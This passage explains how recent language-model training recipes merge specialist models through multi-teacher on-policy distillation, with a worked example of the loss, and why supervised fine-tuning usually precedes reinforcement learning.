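Several recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge them, so preference training may affect only one of the specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists, one for reasoning and tasks that require a series of actions, and the other, called the alignment expert, for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve and cites similar recipes from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Xiaomi.

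The merging method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as its teacher. At each position in the answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and minimizes

Σᵥ π(*v* | *h*) · log[ π(*v* | *h*) / π_teacher(*v* | *h*) ]

Here *h* is the prompt and the answer so far, and the sum covers every possible next token *v*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or about 1.15. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

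Like SFT, this gives the student information at every token, and like RLHF, it trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes. The method works less well when the student and teacher are too different. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how much their most probable next tokens overlap, and notes that a student learns less easily from the teacher when the overlap is low.

*Motif 3* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation because it looks up only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The researchers trained seven specialists, six of them with GRPO. They started the student from a general SFT model and switched off the automatic checks during merging, so the student learned only from its teachers' probabilities.

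Neither people nor programs need to judge the student's answers at this stage. The student can still learn whatever an alignment expert has learned from preferences, much as Alpaca learned from a PPO model by imitating its answers. This makes it harder to measure how much preference training contributes. A developer would have to merge the same specialists again without the preference training and compare the two students, or at least publish the alignment expert's scores before and after that training.

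### SFT is still the usual first stage

The specialists often begin with SFT. In the *Branch and Consolidate* recipe, each one can go through its own large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning before merging. This fits the wider practice described in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of published research by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The survey reports that developers who can train a reliable reward model usually run SFT before reinforcement learning, and that this order typically gives the best reported results.

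Reinforcement learning depends on the model getting some answers right. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct one, and the model usually learns nothing from GRPO. If SFT raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance is about 57%. Jiang and colleagues therefore call SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely succeeds at it. They also prefer SFT as a first stage when good expert examples are available, because it is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning.

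They show that SFT can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which an answer *y* earns the reward

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 / π(*y* | *x*) if *y* is the demonstration, and 0 otherwise

A demonstration has a reward of 2 if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and a reward of 100 if the probability is 1%. The large rewards compensate for how rarely the model would write such answers itself. They also help explain why SFT can teach something new when reinforcement learning cannot get started, and why SFT can move a model far from its earlier behaviour.

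The survey is better evidence about research than about commercial products. Jiang and colleagues drew their main trends from papers that appeared between January 2023 and June 2025, and counted a paper towards a field if it mentioned one of that field's standard datasets at least five times. They found that papers increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning. Good results from combined training do not show that each stage was the best use of its budget, because a model trained with both methods has usually received more data and computing than one trained with a single method.

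SFT has changed since InstructGPT, when labelers wrote the demonstrations. Human annotations made up 2.4% of Llama 3's SFT examples for languages other than English. Olmo 3's reasoning models were fine-tuned on more than two million examples, and other language models generated most of the answers. The answers for general conversation and safety came from DeepSeek-R1, so SFT also passed on some of what R1 had learned through reinforcement learning.
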